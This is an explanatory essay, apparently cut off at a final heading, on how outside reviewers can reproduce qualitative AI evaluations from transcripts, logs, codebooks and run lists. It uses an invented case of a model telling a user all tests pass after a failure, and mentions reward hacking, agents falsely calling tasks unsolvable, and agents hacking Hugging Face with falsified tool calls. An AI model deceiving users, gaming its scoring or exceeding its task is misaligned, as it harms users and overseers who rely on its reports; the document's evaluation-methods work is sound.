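# Reproducing a qualitative AI evaluation from its records and documentation alone

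## What it means to reproduce a judgement about a model

A qualitative evaluation of an AI model produces judgements about the model's behaviour, which people reach by reading and interpreting records of what the model wrote and did. A fixed rule, by contrast, determines a test score. Evaluators use the qualitative method on frontier models, the most capable systems of their day, because many questions developers and governments have about them, such as whether a model lies or does more than its instructions allow, have no answer key. To reproduce such an evaluation, people who took no part in it must reach the same judgements from the same records, without help from the original evaluators.

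The central record is the transcript, the full ordered account of one run. The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* lists a transcript's usual contents as the task instruction, the agent's commentary, the agent's calls to software tools, and the tools' outputs. (An agent is a model that acts through such tools as well as conversing.) Some transcripts also contain visible reasoning. The log is the machine-written file that contains the transcript along with settings, timings, scores and errors.

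Suppose a user asks a model to repair a program. The model edits the code, runs the tests, receives an error message, and then tells the user that the repair is complete and all tests pass. The original evaluator, meaning the person or team who ran the evaluation and wrote it up, reports that the model misled the user about its mistake. This finding combines observations with an interpretation. The error message and the model's closing statement are observations, which anyone can confirm by pointing to passages in the log. "Misled" is an interpretation, a statement about what the observations mean. It implies that the model had registered the failure and told the user otherwise, but the log would contain the same two passages if the model had lost track of the error and written a sloppy summary.

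This kind of reading picks up things that scores miss. In an early exercise, the AI Security Institute ran agents based on 9 models through 71 hacking puzzles, which gave 6,390 samples, many with novel-length transcripts. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts. Several gave up on hard tasks at a high rate, and about 30% of their messages contained words to the effect that the task was unsolvable. A pass rate would record all of this as failure. A program can count some of what the Institute measured, such as how often an agent called a tool, but someone or something has to decide which messages amount to giving up. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) draw the same line in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, where an evaluation needs an evaluator when its criteria have no mathematical definition and nobody has annotated the data beforehand. The evaluator may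 be a person or an AI judge, which is a language model instructed to read transcripts and label or grade them.

Findings like these now affect whether a model is released. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, developers test, fix and retest a model before deciding whether to release it, and they may postpone the release if the system lies or does things nobody assigned to it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that there is "pretty strong evidence" that current systems do not game their tasks to serve a long-term goal. A pass rate alone could not provide that reassurance about motive. Regulators also treat evaluations as evidence of risk. Yet the system card, the report that often accompanies a new model, can give little detail about how the developer reached its results, so readers may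 be unable to check them.

### Four checks on one finding

An outside reviewer is someone who checks a finished evaluation they took no part in. The reviewer works from the evidence package: the logs, settings, run list and write-up that the original evaluator kept for this review, along with the codebook, which contains the written definitions and decision rules for labelling passages or transcripts.

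The simplest check is to compare the write-up with the log. A reader can confirm that the error message appears where the write-up places it, that the closing message contains the quoted words, and that the surrounding lines don't change their meaning. This takes little judgement, and it catches misquotations, passages from the wrong run, and quotations that end too early. It does not catch selective reporting. A write-up could accurately quote one run in which the model did not admit an error and omit nine others in which it admitted the same kind of error.

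Reviewers can also label the same transcripts again with the same codebook. Suppose the codebook defines "misleading" as claiming success after receiving an error message to the contrary. Two readers who work separately, without seeing the original labels, should then mark mostly the same transcripts. Cohen's kappa is a common measure of how well two readers agree beyond what chance would produce. The readers then adjudicate by examining each disagreement and either settling it or recording it as unsettled. High agreement is evidence that different readers can apply the definition consistently, but not that the definition is good. For example, under this definition, a model that had simply lost track of the error would count as misleading the user.

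Having new reviewers read the transcripts without the codebook tests the definition itself. They get a broad question, such as how the model dealt with its errors, and write their own findings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reproducibility of Scientific Results* describes a counterpart in which analysts apply different statistical models to the same raw data. If the new reviewers also report deception, the finding does not depend on the original evaluator's categories. If they report something else, the result is harder to interpret, because they may have disagreed about the model or may just have attended to other things.

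Last, someone can run the evaluation again and collect new transcripts. This is the only check that shows whether the behaviour recurs, and the only one that cannot be done from the records alone.

Reproduction means that new reviewers reach the same finding from the same records, with or without the codebook. Replication means running the evaluation again and reaching the same finding from new records. Checking the quotations is more a precondition of reproduction than an instance of it. Experiments are needed to show whether outsiders can do any of this with a given package and a given amount of time. A pilot validation study is a small first test of whether a review workflow can be carried out and whether it deserves a larger trial.

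Goodman, Fanelli and Ioannidis (2016), in *What does research reproducibility mean?*, reviewed the inconsistent terms that the sciences use for reproducibility and proposed three, which Grant, Wendt and colleagues (2022) restate in *Transparent, Open, and Reproducible Prevention Science*. Methods reproducibility is the ability to get the same results by applying the same procedures to the same data. Results reproducibility requires a new study that follows the same methods and corroborates the first. Inferential reproducibility is the ability to draw qualitatively similar conclusions, of similar strength, from either a new study or a reanalysis of the old data. Strength matters for judgements about models because a reviewer who writes "possibly misled" where the original evaluator wrote "misled" has reproduced only part of the inference.

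The other scheme comes from the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), in which a US expert committee sets out a series of questions. Are the data and analysis clear enough for anyone to check the result? Do they support it? Can a researcher find the result again in the same study context, and then in a broader set of contexts? The committee counts work on the original data, which covers the first two questions, as reproducibility, and a new study with its own data as replication.

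| Check | What the reviewer needs | Goodman and colleagues | National Academies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the quoted evidence | Write-up and logs | Precondition of all three types | Reproducibility: can anyone check the result? |
| Label again with the codebook | Logs and codebook | Methods | Reproducibility: do the data support it? |
| Read afresh | Logs and a broad question | Inferential | Reproducibility, in a loose sense |
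| Run the evaluation again | The model and its settings | Results, and inferential if the conclusions match | Replicability |

The National Academies' definition of reproducibility is an imperfect fit for judgements about a model. It equates reproducibility with computational reproducibility, in which the same data and code under the same conditions give consistent results. But evaluators apply a codebook rather than run code, and two competent people can apply it carefully and still disagree. A closer match is what Leonelli (2018), in *Re-Thinking Reproducibility as a Criterion for Research Quality*, calls reproducible observation, the expectation that any skilled observer would pick out similar patterns. Her examples include physicians who diagnose from radiographs, which resemble transcripts in that they stay the same while their readers change.

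Sources define "reproducibility" and "replicability" differently. In 2016, the Association for Computing Machinery published a scheme that used "replicability" for work with the original author's digital material and "reproducibility" for work with new material, the reverse of the National Academies' usage. *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* defines reproducibility by agreement with replication studies, so a study may score high without anyone rereading its original records.

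### Why running it again is often impossible

For a closed model, one that the developer offers only as a service while keeping the model itself private, replication meets three obstacles.

Language models typically choose their words by sampling from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can lead to different transcripts. Suppose that the model in the invented case misreports an error in one run out of twenty, and that runs are independent. The probability that ten new runs contain no instance is then 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. An evaluator would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. A failed rerun is therefore weak evidence against a finding about a rare behaviour. It is no evidence against a finding about one transcript, because a new run doesn't change what the model did in the original. Leonelli cites the philosopher John Norton for the general point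 that a result may remain credible after a failed replication, and that a successful replication may not be enough to make an implausible result credible.

Developers retire models, and evaluators often work on a pre-release version that other people never get to use. The evaluators' own access can also be short. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with the Astra model before its release but received four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, notes that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Once access ends, the transcripts are what remains for an outsider to examine.

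Carro and colleagues list what an evaluator should specify to identify the system evaluated: the name and version, details of the architecture and parameters where possible, the means of access, the temperature (which controls how random the sampling is), the auxiliary tools and the computing budget. An outsider can fix only some of these for a closed model, because others are hidden. In the AI Security Institute's exercise, one agent set off the provider's policy-violation detector in 30% of its attempts. If the provider adjusts a detector like that, a rerun may yield different transcripts from an unchanged model, and an outsider may have no way to tell whether the detector or the model changed.

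The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between a study that others could repeat, given a good description, and one that gives the same result when repeated. An evaluation of a closed model may not be reproducible even in the first sense, despite flawless documentation, if the model is no longer available.

### Whether interpretive work should be reproducible at all

Labelling again and reading afresh both assume that agreement among independent readers is worth having, which many qualitative researchers doubt. Guba (1981), in *Criteria for Assessing the Trustworthiness of Naturalistic Inquiries*, described a tradition that assumes multiple realities and expects inquiry to diverge as more becomes known. Its researchers use themselves as the instrument and draw on tacit knowledge, which is what a person knows but cannot put into words. Under those assumptions, two readers may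 disagree even though both have worked well.

In *Naturalistic Inquiry* (1985), Guba and Yvonna Lincoln proposed the audit as a way to check such work. According to UConn's *Trustworthiness*, a university course page that summarises the book, an auditor examines the process and product of the inquiry, asking whether the conclusions trace back to their sources and whether the data support them. Researchers keep a trail of notes and drafts to make this possible. The page also lists an alternative, marked "not recommended", in which teams handle the data separately and in effect conduct independent inquiries. The audit thus requires more than accurate quotation, since the auditor also judges whether the interpretation is coherent, but less than reproduction, since the auditor does not have to reach the finding independently.

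In *The Tumult over Transparency*, a 2020 editorial essay on management research, Pratt, Kaplan and Whittington object to replication as a standard. They were responding to proposals like that of Aguinis and Solarino, who examined 52 articles in the *Strategic Management Journal*, found none transparent enough for any form of replication, and offered 12 criteria for improving transparency. Pratt and colleagues argue that replication, in which they include attempts to get identical findings from the same data, "misses the point" of work that builds theory rather than testing it. They add that organisations keep changing, so an exact replication would itself be an anomaly that needed explaining. They also object on practical grounds that good interviewers adapt their questions as they go, and that publishing interview notes can expose interviewees.

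Only some of this carries over to models. The argument that the world changes applies to rerunning an evaluation, but not to rereading a fixed transcript. Publishing transcripts from a test environment doesn't risk a boss recognising an employee's interview, but there are other reasons to withhold them. Some contain real users' conversations, and the AI Security Institute's hacking tasks were private. An evaluator who spent weeks talking with the model had more material than the reviewer, but one who only read transcripts had the same material.

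The argument about purpose is stronger. Pratt and colleagues confine it to inductive and abductive research, in which the concepts emerge from the material. Some evaluators work this way, reading without fixed categories and building the codebook as they go. Their work is close to theory building, and it would be odd to fault it because strangers did not arrive at the same themes unprompted. But "this model misled the user" is a claim about a particular system, and a developer who cites it for or against a release is using it as a diagnosis.

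The usual reply is that a finding which justifies a decision about other people must at least be open to checking. Political scientists have argued over a similar demand. *Transparency in Qualitative Research* describes a quarter-century of efforts to make scholars' claims "more readily evaluable by others". Some advocates equated research transparency with transparency in public administration, which Rossello criticises as incautious. The comparison suits model releases better than scholarship, because the people who will live with a model's behaviour had no say in the evaluation, and the company that reports the finding often has a financial stake in it. In *Transparency in Practice in Qualitative Research*, Kapiszewski and Karcher write that openness involves access to the evidence, an account of how it came about, and an account of how the researcher interpreted it.

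Pratt and colleagues could accept much of this. They define trustworthiness by whether a reader can assess the researchers' honesty and the reasonableness of their conclusions, and they deny that anyone should take qualitative work on the researchers' word. The Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* announces a similar shift, in which "trustworthiness" will replace "reproducibility" in the organisation's mission statement.

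The reply supports giving a checker access, though the checker might be a reviewer bound to confidentiality rather than the public. It does not establish that readers must agree, or that they would be right if they did. The National Academies illustrate the second point with arrows that land in a tight cluster far from the bull's-eye. Readers who share a habit of seeing intent in machine output could likewise agree and be wrong. The reply also offers no rule for cases where every quotation checks out but careful readers still disagree about whether "misled" is the right word. Whoever decides on the release then has to act on a contested interpretation, but openness lets the people affected find out that it was contested.

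## Preserving the evidence a reviewer will need

An outside reviewer can check only the evidence that someone kept. With a closed model, the evaluator has to save that evidence during the evaluation, because it may be impossible to run the model again. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) sort the contents of a log into inputs, execution and outputs.

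Inputs are everything the agent receives before it acts: the task, its constraints, the definitions of its tools, and the system prompt, which contains standing instructions for the whole session. In the invented example, a model told a user that all tests had passed after it received an error message. If its system prompt ordered it to end every job with a cheerful confirmation, most reviewers would partly blame the prompt. If a tool definition described errors from an old test suite as harmless, its claim may have been an honest mistake. Without the inputs, a reviewer can't tell whether the model was following instructions. Kirgis and colleagues point out that these inputs come partly from the benchmark, partly from the model's provider and partly from the scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and prompts), so it can be hard to work out later what the agent received. Saving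 the assembled text that went to the model is safer than saving the templates used to build it.

Execution is the loop in which the model writes something, calls a tool, receives the result and continues. The package needs every step, in order. The charge that the model misled the user depends on the error message having reached the model, and it may not have. *scbench inspect evals*, a blog post about moving a benchmark to Inspect, the AI Security Institute's evaluation software, reports that Inspect cut tool output at 16 kilobytes by default, so a large table could lose its end without an explicit error. If the error message was in the missing part, the model never saw it. An evaluator who keeps the full tool output should therefore also mark where the model's copy stopped.

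Outputs are the agent's final answer and the grading of it. Kirgis and colleagues want the log to include the grader's input, its rubric (the written rules for grading) and its decision, because grading is a source of variation. A reviewer needs the input to tell whether an AI judge read the whole transcript or only the last message, and the rubric to tell whether the judge applied the definition or made up its own. Using all of these records, Kirgis and colleagues found errors in half the tasks of τ-Bench Airline, a customer-service benchmark.

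The package also needs facts about how the evaluator ran the model.

| Item | Question nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, and any fallback model | Which system wrote this message? |
| Sampling settings | How much should responses vary between runs? |
| Reasoning effort | How much thinking did the model do before it answered? |
| Limits on messages, tokens and time | Did the model stop, or did the software stop it? |
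| Versions of the software and evaluation code | Could a bug explain the behaviour? |
| Start and end times | Did the provider change the service between runs? |
| List of all runs | How often did the behaviour occur? |

Temperature used to be the most important sampling setting, but for some new models an evaluator can't choose it. According to the AI Security Institute's *Reasoning*, GPT-6 Astra rejects a temperature setting and accepts a level of reasoning effort instead. The default level differs even between models from the same developer, such as Claude Opus 4.8 (high) and Claude Opus 5.5 (medium). An evaluator who runs both at their defaults compares them at different levels of effort, and if the record says only "default settings", a reader would have to look up the defaults to notice.

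Reviewers also need to know which software version was used. For example, a changelog from AISI includes a fix for a bug that cut off long responses from Google's Gemini models at a per-request output cap. Without the version number, a reviewer who finds an abrupt ending in an old Gemini transcript can't tell whether this bug could be the cause.

### The run list

Three striking transcripts look the same in a write-up whether they came from 5 runs or 5,000. In the first case the model misbehaved in 60% of runs, and in the second in 0.06%. These rates are far apart even allowing for the small sample. If the runs are independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 15% to 95% for 5 runs and 0.01% to 0.18% for 5,000. A reviewer who has the three transcripts but no run list cannot tell which case they have.

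A reviewer will also need the failed and discarded runs. Suppose an evaluator makes 200 runs, discards 150 because a tool crashed or the connection dropped, finds the behaviour in 10 of the remaining 50, and reports a rate of 20%. If nobody kept the discarded runs, the rate over all 200 could be anything from 5%, if none of the 150 contained the behaviour, to 80%, if all of them did. This loss is serious for a finding about honesty, because a tool crash is the sort of event a model might misreport.

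The same applies to runs before the official evaluation. An evaluator who tried twelve prompts and reported only the one that produced deception has learned something about that prompt, but readers will take the result as a fact about the model unless the list includes the other eleven.

An evaluator may also read only some of the runs. If an evaluator reads 40 transcripts out of 5,000 and finds three cases, the rate is 3 in 40 among those read. That rate is a fair estimate for the other 4,960 only if the evaluator picked the 40 at random. If a keyword search picked them, the three cases show little more than that the whole batch contains at least three. So the list should have a row for every run started, with its identifier, date, prompt version and settings, how it ended, who or what read it, and the reason for any exclusion.

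Some findings don't need a denominator. Kirgis and colleagues observe that an analysis of safety may require only a small number of identified incidents, such as a coding agent deleting a database. One genuine transcript is enough to show that a model can do this in the conditions of the test. The run list becomes essential when words like "often", "tends to" or "rarely" appear in the write-up, and they are very common in qualitative findings.

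### What evaluation software saves

Inspect is a useful example of how software stores these records because many evaluators use it. AISI lists Apollo Research and METR, which test frontier models for dangerous behaviour, among Inspect's users. AISI's *Log Files* explains that Inspect writes a log for each task, either in JSON (a text format for structured data) or in a compressed format about an eighth of the size.

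The top level of the log identifies the model, the settings, the software packages and the revision of the evaluation code. AISI's *inspect_ai.log* describes a flag for code with changes not yet committed to the version history. When that flag is set, the revision number doesn't fully identify what ran. The level below contains the samples, each of which is one attempt at one task, with its messages, tool calls, scores, errors and times. Each call to the model has fields for the messages sent, the tools available, the settings, the output and the number of retries, according to AISI's *inspect_ai.event*.

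Inspect writes a log even when a run crashes or someone interrupts it. AISI advises users to check that a log's status is "success" before they analyse its results. That makes sense for scores, but a reviewer of behaviour should read the unsuccessful logs too. To save storage, Inspect by default keeps the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and any calls that fail. An evaluator who wants an exact record of what the software and the provider sent each other has to turn on full logging before the run.

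A reviewer can grade a saved log again without rerunning the model. In the procedure described in AISI's *Scoring Workflow*, the user gives Inspect an existing log and a scorer, and Inspect applies the scorer to the stored samples. The scorer may be the original one, a new one, or the same rubric with a different AI judge. By default, Inspect puts the new scores alongside the old ones in a new file. An overwrite option removes the old scores, but anyone preparing an evidence package should not use it, since the reviewer needs the original labels for comparison. AISI also warns that rescoring runs code named in the log, so a reviewer should rescore only logs from a trusted source.

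Regrading can answer questions about the judge, but not about how the model would have behaved in other circumstances. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make this distinction for human oversight of agents in *READY or Not*. Saved records are enough to compare rules for accepting or rejecting finished work, but a rule that has someone intervene partway changes what happens next, so the evaluator must run or simulate the agent again. In the invented case, a reviewer can relabel the closing message using the records, but would need the model to learn whether it would have admitted the error if the user had asked.

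Published results rarely include all the basic settings needed for a rerun. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected 50,461 results from leaderboards, evaluation software and community contributions, and checked each for a minimal set of fields that a rerun would require. They found that 96.5% of the results lacked at least one field. The maximum output length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. For tests of agents, the minimal set also includes the evaluation plan and limits, which were missing from every result. Where both the developer and an outside evaluator had reported results for the same model and benchmark (180 combinations), the developers' entries contained on average 0.0% of the basic fields, compared with 16.6% for the outside evaluators' entries.

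These figures cover benchmark scores, so they don't give a rate for qualitative evaluations. A blank field means only that the setting was absent from the sources the project collected. The setting may be in an appendix or in the evaluator's own files, and a blank temperature field is correct for a model that rejects temperature settings. But the check was lenient, because it didn't cover random seeds, hardware or transcripts. Software like Inspect saves most of these settings automatically, so a good part of the loss probably happens between the log and the publication, and attaching the logs would fix that with little effort.

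### Raw and summarised reasoning

Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and it is often the best evidence about intent. In its *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025), METR described using this reasoning to detect and catalogue reward hacking, in which a model exploits the scoring instead of doing the task. METR concluded that the models knew the cheating went against users' intentions, which would be hard to conclude from their actions alone.

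Some providers release the full reasoning and others only a summary. Suppose the raw reasoning in the invented case includes the thought that two tests still fail but the user will want good news. A summary might reduce this to a line about reviewing the test results and preparing a reply, which fits deception and carelessness equally well. A summary is a person's or model's interpretation of the record, and the evidence package should label it as such. Some tools now support this labeling. In April 2026, Meridian Labs (2026) changed its transcript-analysis software, Inspect Scout, to distinguish thinking, summaries of thinking, and redacted thinking.

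An empty reasoning field is ambiguous too. AISI notes that GPT-5.6 models may do no reasoning on prompts they treat as easy. Some providers report how many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) went into reasoning, which helps show whether the model reasoned. If the log has a count of 3,000 reasoning tokens but no reasoning text, the model reasoned and the reviewer can't see it, whereas a count of zero means the model did no reasoning.

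Even the raw text of a chain of thought may leave out some of the model's reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring legibility (whether a person can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the chain contains all the reasoning the model needed for its answer). If coverage is poor, finding no deceptive reasoning in the chain is only weak evidence that there was none.

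### Testing whether the records are intact and complete

A cryptographic hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing one character in the file produces a different hash, and with a modern hash function nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If the evaluator sends the hashes to the reviewer on the day the runs end, the reviewer can recompute them months later and confirm that the files have not changed. A timestamp from an independent service shows that a file existed by a certain date.

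Neither shows that the file was accurate or that it was the only one. An evaluator could delete the awkward runs and then hash the rest. Hashing also can't detect a record that was false from the start. According to the forum post *The agents used better integrity primitives than their...*, 96 transcripts in METR's investigation of the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, contained falsified tool calls. Dates inside a log are weaker evidence than an independent timestamp because whoever wrote the log "controls every field in it", as AISI notes in a passage on the danger of running code from other people's logs. Inspect keeps a history of score edits, with author and reason, but a user can also load a log, change it and save it without adding to that history. Regrading or converting a log also changes its hash, so the evaluator should keep an untouched original.

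Counting makes missing runs easier to find. The number of samples in the logs should equal the number of tasks times the number of repeats, and should match the run list. Some discrepancies are harmless. When someone retries a crashed run, Inspect creates a second file and reuses the finished samples, so a reviewer who adds up the files may count those samples twice. A response that the software retrieved from its cache is a copy of an earlier one and doesn't count as a new observation. AISI's *inspect log* also lists commands for excluding samples from a finished log's metrics or scoring them as empty attempts. Both can change a reported rate, so the reviewer should ask why the evaluator used them.

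Next, the reviewer can look for files that end too early. In Inspect, a log whose status is still "started" after the evaluation is over usually comes from a crash, and a separate field records which limit, if any, stopped a sample. A transcript that ends with a tool call and no result is worth checking whatever its status.

Gaps in the middle of a log are harder to see, but comparing consecutive model calls helps. Each call is stored with its input messages, so the input to one call should normally contain the output of the previous call. If a sentence appears in the output but not in the next input, then someone edited the file, the software lost something, or the scaffold shortened the conversation to save space. Shortening is common and legitimate, but it weakens a finding of deception if it removed the error message from the model's input.

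The most demanding test is to trace a random sample of events to a source outside the log. Inspect stores the request and response identifiers that many providers assign, and a provider can use these to look up a particular call. Some organisations also route their calls through a layer that keeps its own record, and AISI has published the design of one. If 1% of events are false, a sample of 100 has about a 63% chance of including at least one, and the reviewer would need to sample 299 events for a 95% chance.

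The direction of tracing matters as much as the sample size. A reviewer who starts from the log and looks for each event in the provider's records can find invented or altered events, but not runs missing from the log. To find those, the reviewer has to start from the provider's records or the bill and look for each call in the logs. Few outsiders will have that access, so most reviews will have to rely on the evaluator's word that the run list is complete.

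### Redaction and restricted access

Evaluators and developers have real reasons to withhold transcripts. Kirgis and colleagues list contamination, trade secrets and privacy. Contamination happens when test tasks become public and end up in the training data of later models, which can then score well from memory. Transcripts from tests of biological or hacking skills may also contain instructions that would help someone do harm. Sharing transcripts in confidence is risky too, because the recipient becomes a target for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March 2026, and that in May attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data.

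Kirgis and colleagues propose anonymising the transcripts and giving independent evaluators gated access, meaning that approved people can read them under agreed conditions. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes conditions that include six levels of confidentiality, from public to material that only certain staff may see. Under this kind of arrangement, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026) also covers the redactions Anthropic made for the public version.

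Gated access preserves the exact words, which makes it the best option for a judgement like "misled". But few people get access, their time is limited, and the developer may decide what they examine. After the Hugging Face hack, three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), while OpenAI's own account also covered what came before and after. Because the public can't see the transcripts, people without access can't check the investigators' work.

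Paraphrasing a record lets more people see the material, but a paraphrase is a poor substitute for any passage a finding depends on. A paraphrase such as "the model concealed the failure from the user" already contains the conclusion the reviewer is supposed to test. Paraphrasing does less damage where the wording doesn't matter, such as in the technical steps of an exploit when the question is whether the model exceeded its instructions. Even there, a marker giving the type and length of the missing text is often better, because it shows the reviewer exactly where the original stops. If the evaluator also provides a hash of the unredacted file, someone with access to that file can later confirm that it is the same record.

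A third option is a statement of what is missing. METR's Hugging Face report opens with the statement that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) has a similar statement covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR, those companies could approve which non-public evidence it disclosed but had no editorial control over that report. Such a statement takes little effort to write and tells readers whether the gaps affect the findings. Readers can't check it, so its value depends on who wrote it. A developer's statement about its own evaluation gives readers only the developer's word, whereas METR was vouching for another organisation's redactions.

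## Writing the documentation so that evidence and interpretation stay apart

Even with the complete logs, a reviewer has to work out how the evaluator got from them to the finding. If the write-up says only that the model deceived the user and names a log file, the reviewer must accept or reject the finding as a whole. An evaluator can avoid this by recording five things separately. The passage is a place in the transcript. The observation describes what the passage contains, and the label assigns the observed behaviour to a category in the codebook. The finding states what the labelled behaviour means. A wider claim extends the finding beyond the runs the evaluator read, for example to how the model usually behaves or whether it is fit for release.

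Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, separated similar steps when comparing the source code of 13 coding agents. For each feature, the template had one entry for what the code does, one for the category and the reason for choosing it, and one for the file and line number. When the code was ambiguous, Rombaut recorded the uncertainty instead of picking a category. When an agent lacked a feature, Rombaut recorded that too, so readers could tell an absence from an oversight. This separation is easier with source code than with transcripts because programmers rarely disagree for long about what a line of code does.

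### One finding written out in full

Suppose the log of the program repair comes from run 17 of an evaluation. Message 1 is the user's request. At message 31 the model runs the 12 tests for the file it edited, and all pass. Message 42 shows one failure in the full set of 48 tests. The model makes one more tool call at message 43 and gets the result at message 44. At message 45 it tells the user that the repair is complete and all tests pass.

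| Step | What the evaluator writes | What else a reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Passage | Run 17, message 42, last line; message 45, first sentence | The messages before and between |
| Observation | The test tool returned "47 passed, 1 failed". The model later wrote to the user that "all tests pass". Messages 43 and 44 contain no new test run. | The range of messages searched for anything reported as absent |
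| Label | False success report | The codebook rule, its version, and who applied it |
| Finding | The model deceived the user about the test results | The meaning of "deceived", the evidence that the model had registered the failure, and the rival readings |
| Wider claim | The model tends to hide failures from users | The number of runs with a failure to report, and what the model said in each |

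Under the codebook, this label applies when the model tells the user that a check succeeded, although the latest result of that check in its input was a failure. The rule does not mention what the model knew or wanted, and the label's name should not either. If the evaluator had called it "deception", anyone who accepted the label would also have accepted the finding.

"Deceived" needs its own definition. The evaluator might define it as telling the user something the model had registered as false, and count a failure as registered if the model acted on it. This definition leaves open whether a model has beliefs and gives the reviewer an action to look for in the records.

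A reviewer who thinks the model simply misread the test output would accept the label, since the report was false whatever the cause, but reject the finding. If the model opened the file containing the failed test in message 43, it had very probably registered the failure, but if it deleted a temporary file, both readings remain possible. The model's visible reasoning might also help, but *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) warns that such reasoning can be a rationalisation after the fact, only loosely connected to the computation behind the answer. The evaluator should therefore cite the tool call even when the reasoning looks clear.

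Another reviewer might think that "all tests" meant the 12 tests the model ran at message 31. If so, the label would be wrong, because the rule applies only if the model reported the failed check as a success. The reviewer should check message 1 to see what the user requested. If the user asked for the full set to pass, "all tests" would naturally mean all 48, and the label stands. If the user asked only about the tests for the edited file, the closing message was true of those tests, though it would have been better to mention the failure.

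Both reviewers reject "deceived", so their answers would look identical if they only reported a yes or no. But they disagree with the evaluator at different steps and would need different messages to change their minds. The evaluator can help by listing the competing interpretations and the passages that count for or against each. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (2026) includes a similar requirement in its instructions for a language model that labels logs. The model has to copy a passage word for word, give the step numbers, and state what would change its interpretation.

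Layout can help keep evidence and interpretation apart. The rubric in *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) allows interpretation in machine-written reports only inside marked blocks. The rest of the text has to be descriptive and cite a figure, table or dataset statistic. If an evaluation write-up followed the same rule, a reviewer could quickly check that an interpretive word such as "deceived" never appears outside a block.

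The wider claim is the step the public is most likely to see. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) examines the system card for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which gave the model a "Medium" risk score for persuasion. Below the score, OpenAI explained that voice was low risk and that text only marginally crossed the threshold for medium. Samadi argues that readers should be able to see what the evaluator tested, the comparison, the threshold, the safeguards in place and the remaining uncertainty. Readers need the same information about a claim that a model "tends to hide failures", and the evaluator should say whether it means more often than other models or more often than a user would tolerate, since it could mean either.

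### Writing a codebook entry

An entry for the label in run 17 could look like this.

| Part of the entry | False success report |
|---|---|
| Definition | The model tells the user that a check succeeded, although the latest result of that check in its input was a failure |
| Counts | "All tests pass" after a run with one failure; "the file is saved" after a write error |
| Does not count | A prediction, such as "this should work now"; saying nothing about the failure |
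| Borderline | "Everything works" counts if the user had asked for the tests to pass, and otherwise does not |
| When unsure | Label as "unclear" and quote the words that caused the doubt |

Each exclusion is a decision that someone could dispute. A model that doesn't mention a failed test may mislead the user just as badly, so an evaluator who cares about omissions needs a second label for them.

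*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) gives similar advice for AI judges. It recommends defining every category, with examples that fit and examples that don't, and sometimes adding an "other" category for cases the rubric missed. It also recommends that the judge cite the relevant lines, because judges sometimes report content that is clearly not in the transcript. Anything that affects what counts should be in the rubric, not in the surrounding prompt. Otherwise the judge and the human readers who check it may use different definitions.

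Good rules for borderline cases usually come from real examples. For *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), two researchers analysed 22 interviews about whether people or a chatbot had directed their conversations, and drafted their decision rules from six of them. If a participant only acknowledged the chatbot's suggestion, the researchers recorded an intention on the chatbot's side. If the participant acted on it, for example by visiting a place the chatbot had recommended, they also recorded human agency and execution. Someone outside the study can apply this rule without sharing the researchers' theory of agency.

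The default for unclear cases can change the result a lot. If 12 of 100 transcripts clearly fit a label and another 10 are doubtful, a default of "no" gives a rate of 12% and a default of "yes" gives 22%. Labeling the doubtful transcripts "unclear" lets the reader see both rates.

Definitions also change during the work. Dubois and colleagues sorted refusals in hacking tasks into categories, including indirect refusal, in which the agent avoided the task without openly refusing. When they checked the results, they found that some models had abandoned tasks while claiming the task was unsolvable or the test environment was faulty, so they added abandoning a task as unsolvable to the definition. That may be sensible, but a model that wrongly concludes that a task is impossible now counts as refusing it, and the refusal rate can rise without any change in the transcripts. A reviewer with only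 the final definition would not know that it had changed. The evaluator should keep every version, with its date and the case that prompted the change, and relabel any transcripts labelled under earlier versions.

At some point the codebook has to stop changing. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) froze its codebook after an exploratory phase, before the main labelling. It also fixed the unit, labelling the AI's behaviour one message at a time. The unit matters because if a model writes "all tests pass" in three messages of one transcript, an evaluator counting messages records three cases, while an evaluator counting transcripts records one.

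For *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026), a language model suggested an existing or new category for each description of an agent's behaviour, and six co-authors decided whether to accept it. They tested the fourth version of the codebook on descriptions they had held back, which is fairer than reusing the cases that shaped the definitions. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) says that a report on an AI judge should list the criteria its developers considered and dropped. If a report omits a dropped label, a reviewer can't ask whether the evaluator dropped it because readers couldn't apply it or because its results were inconvenient.

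### Audit trails and changes of mind

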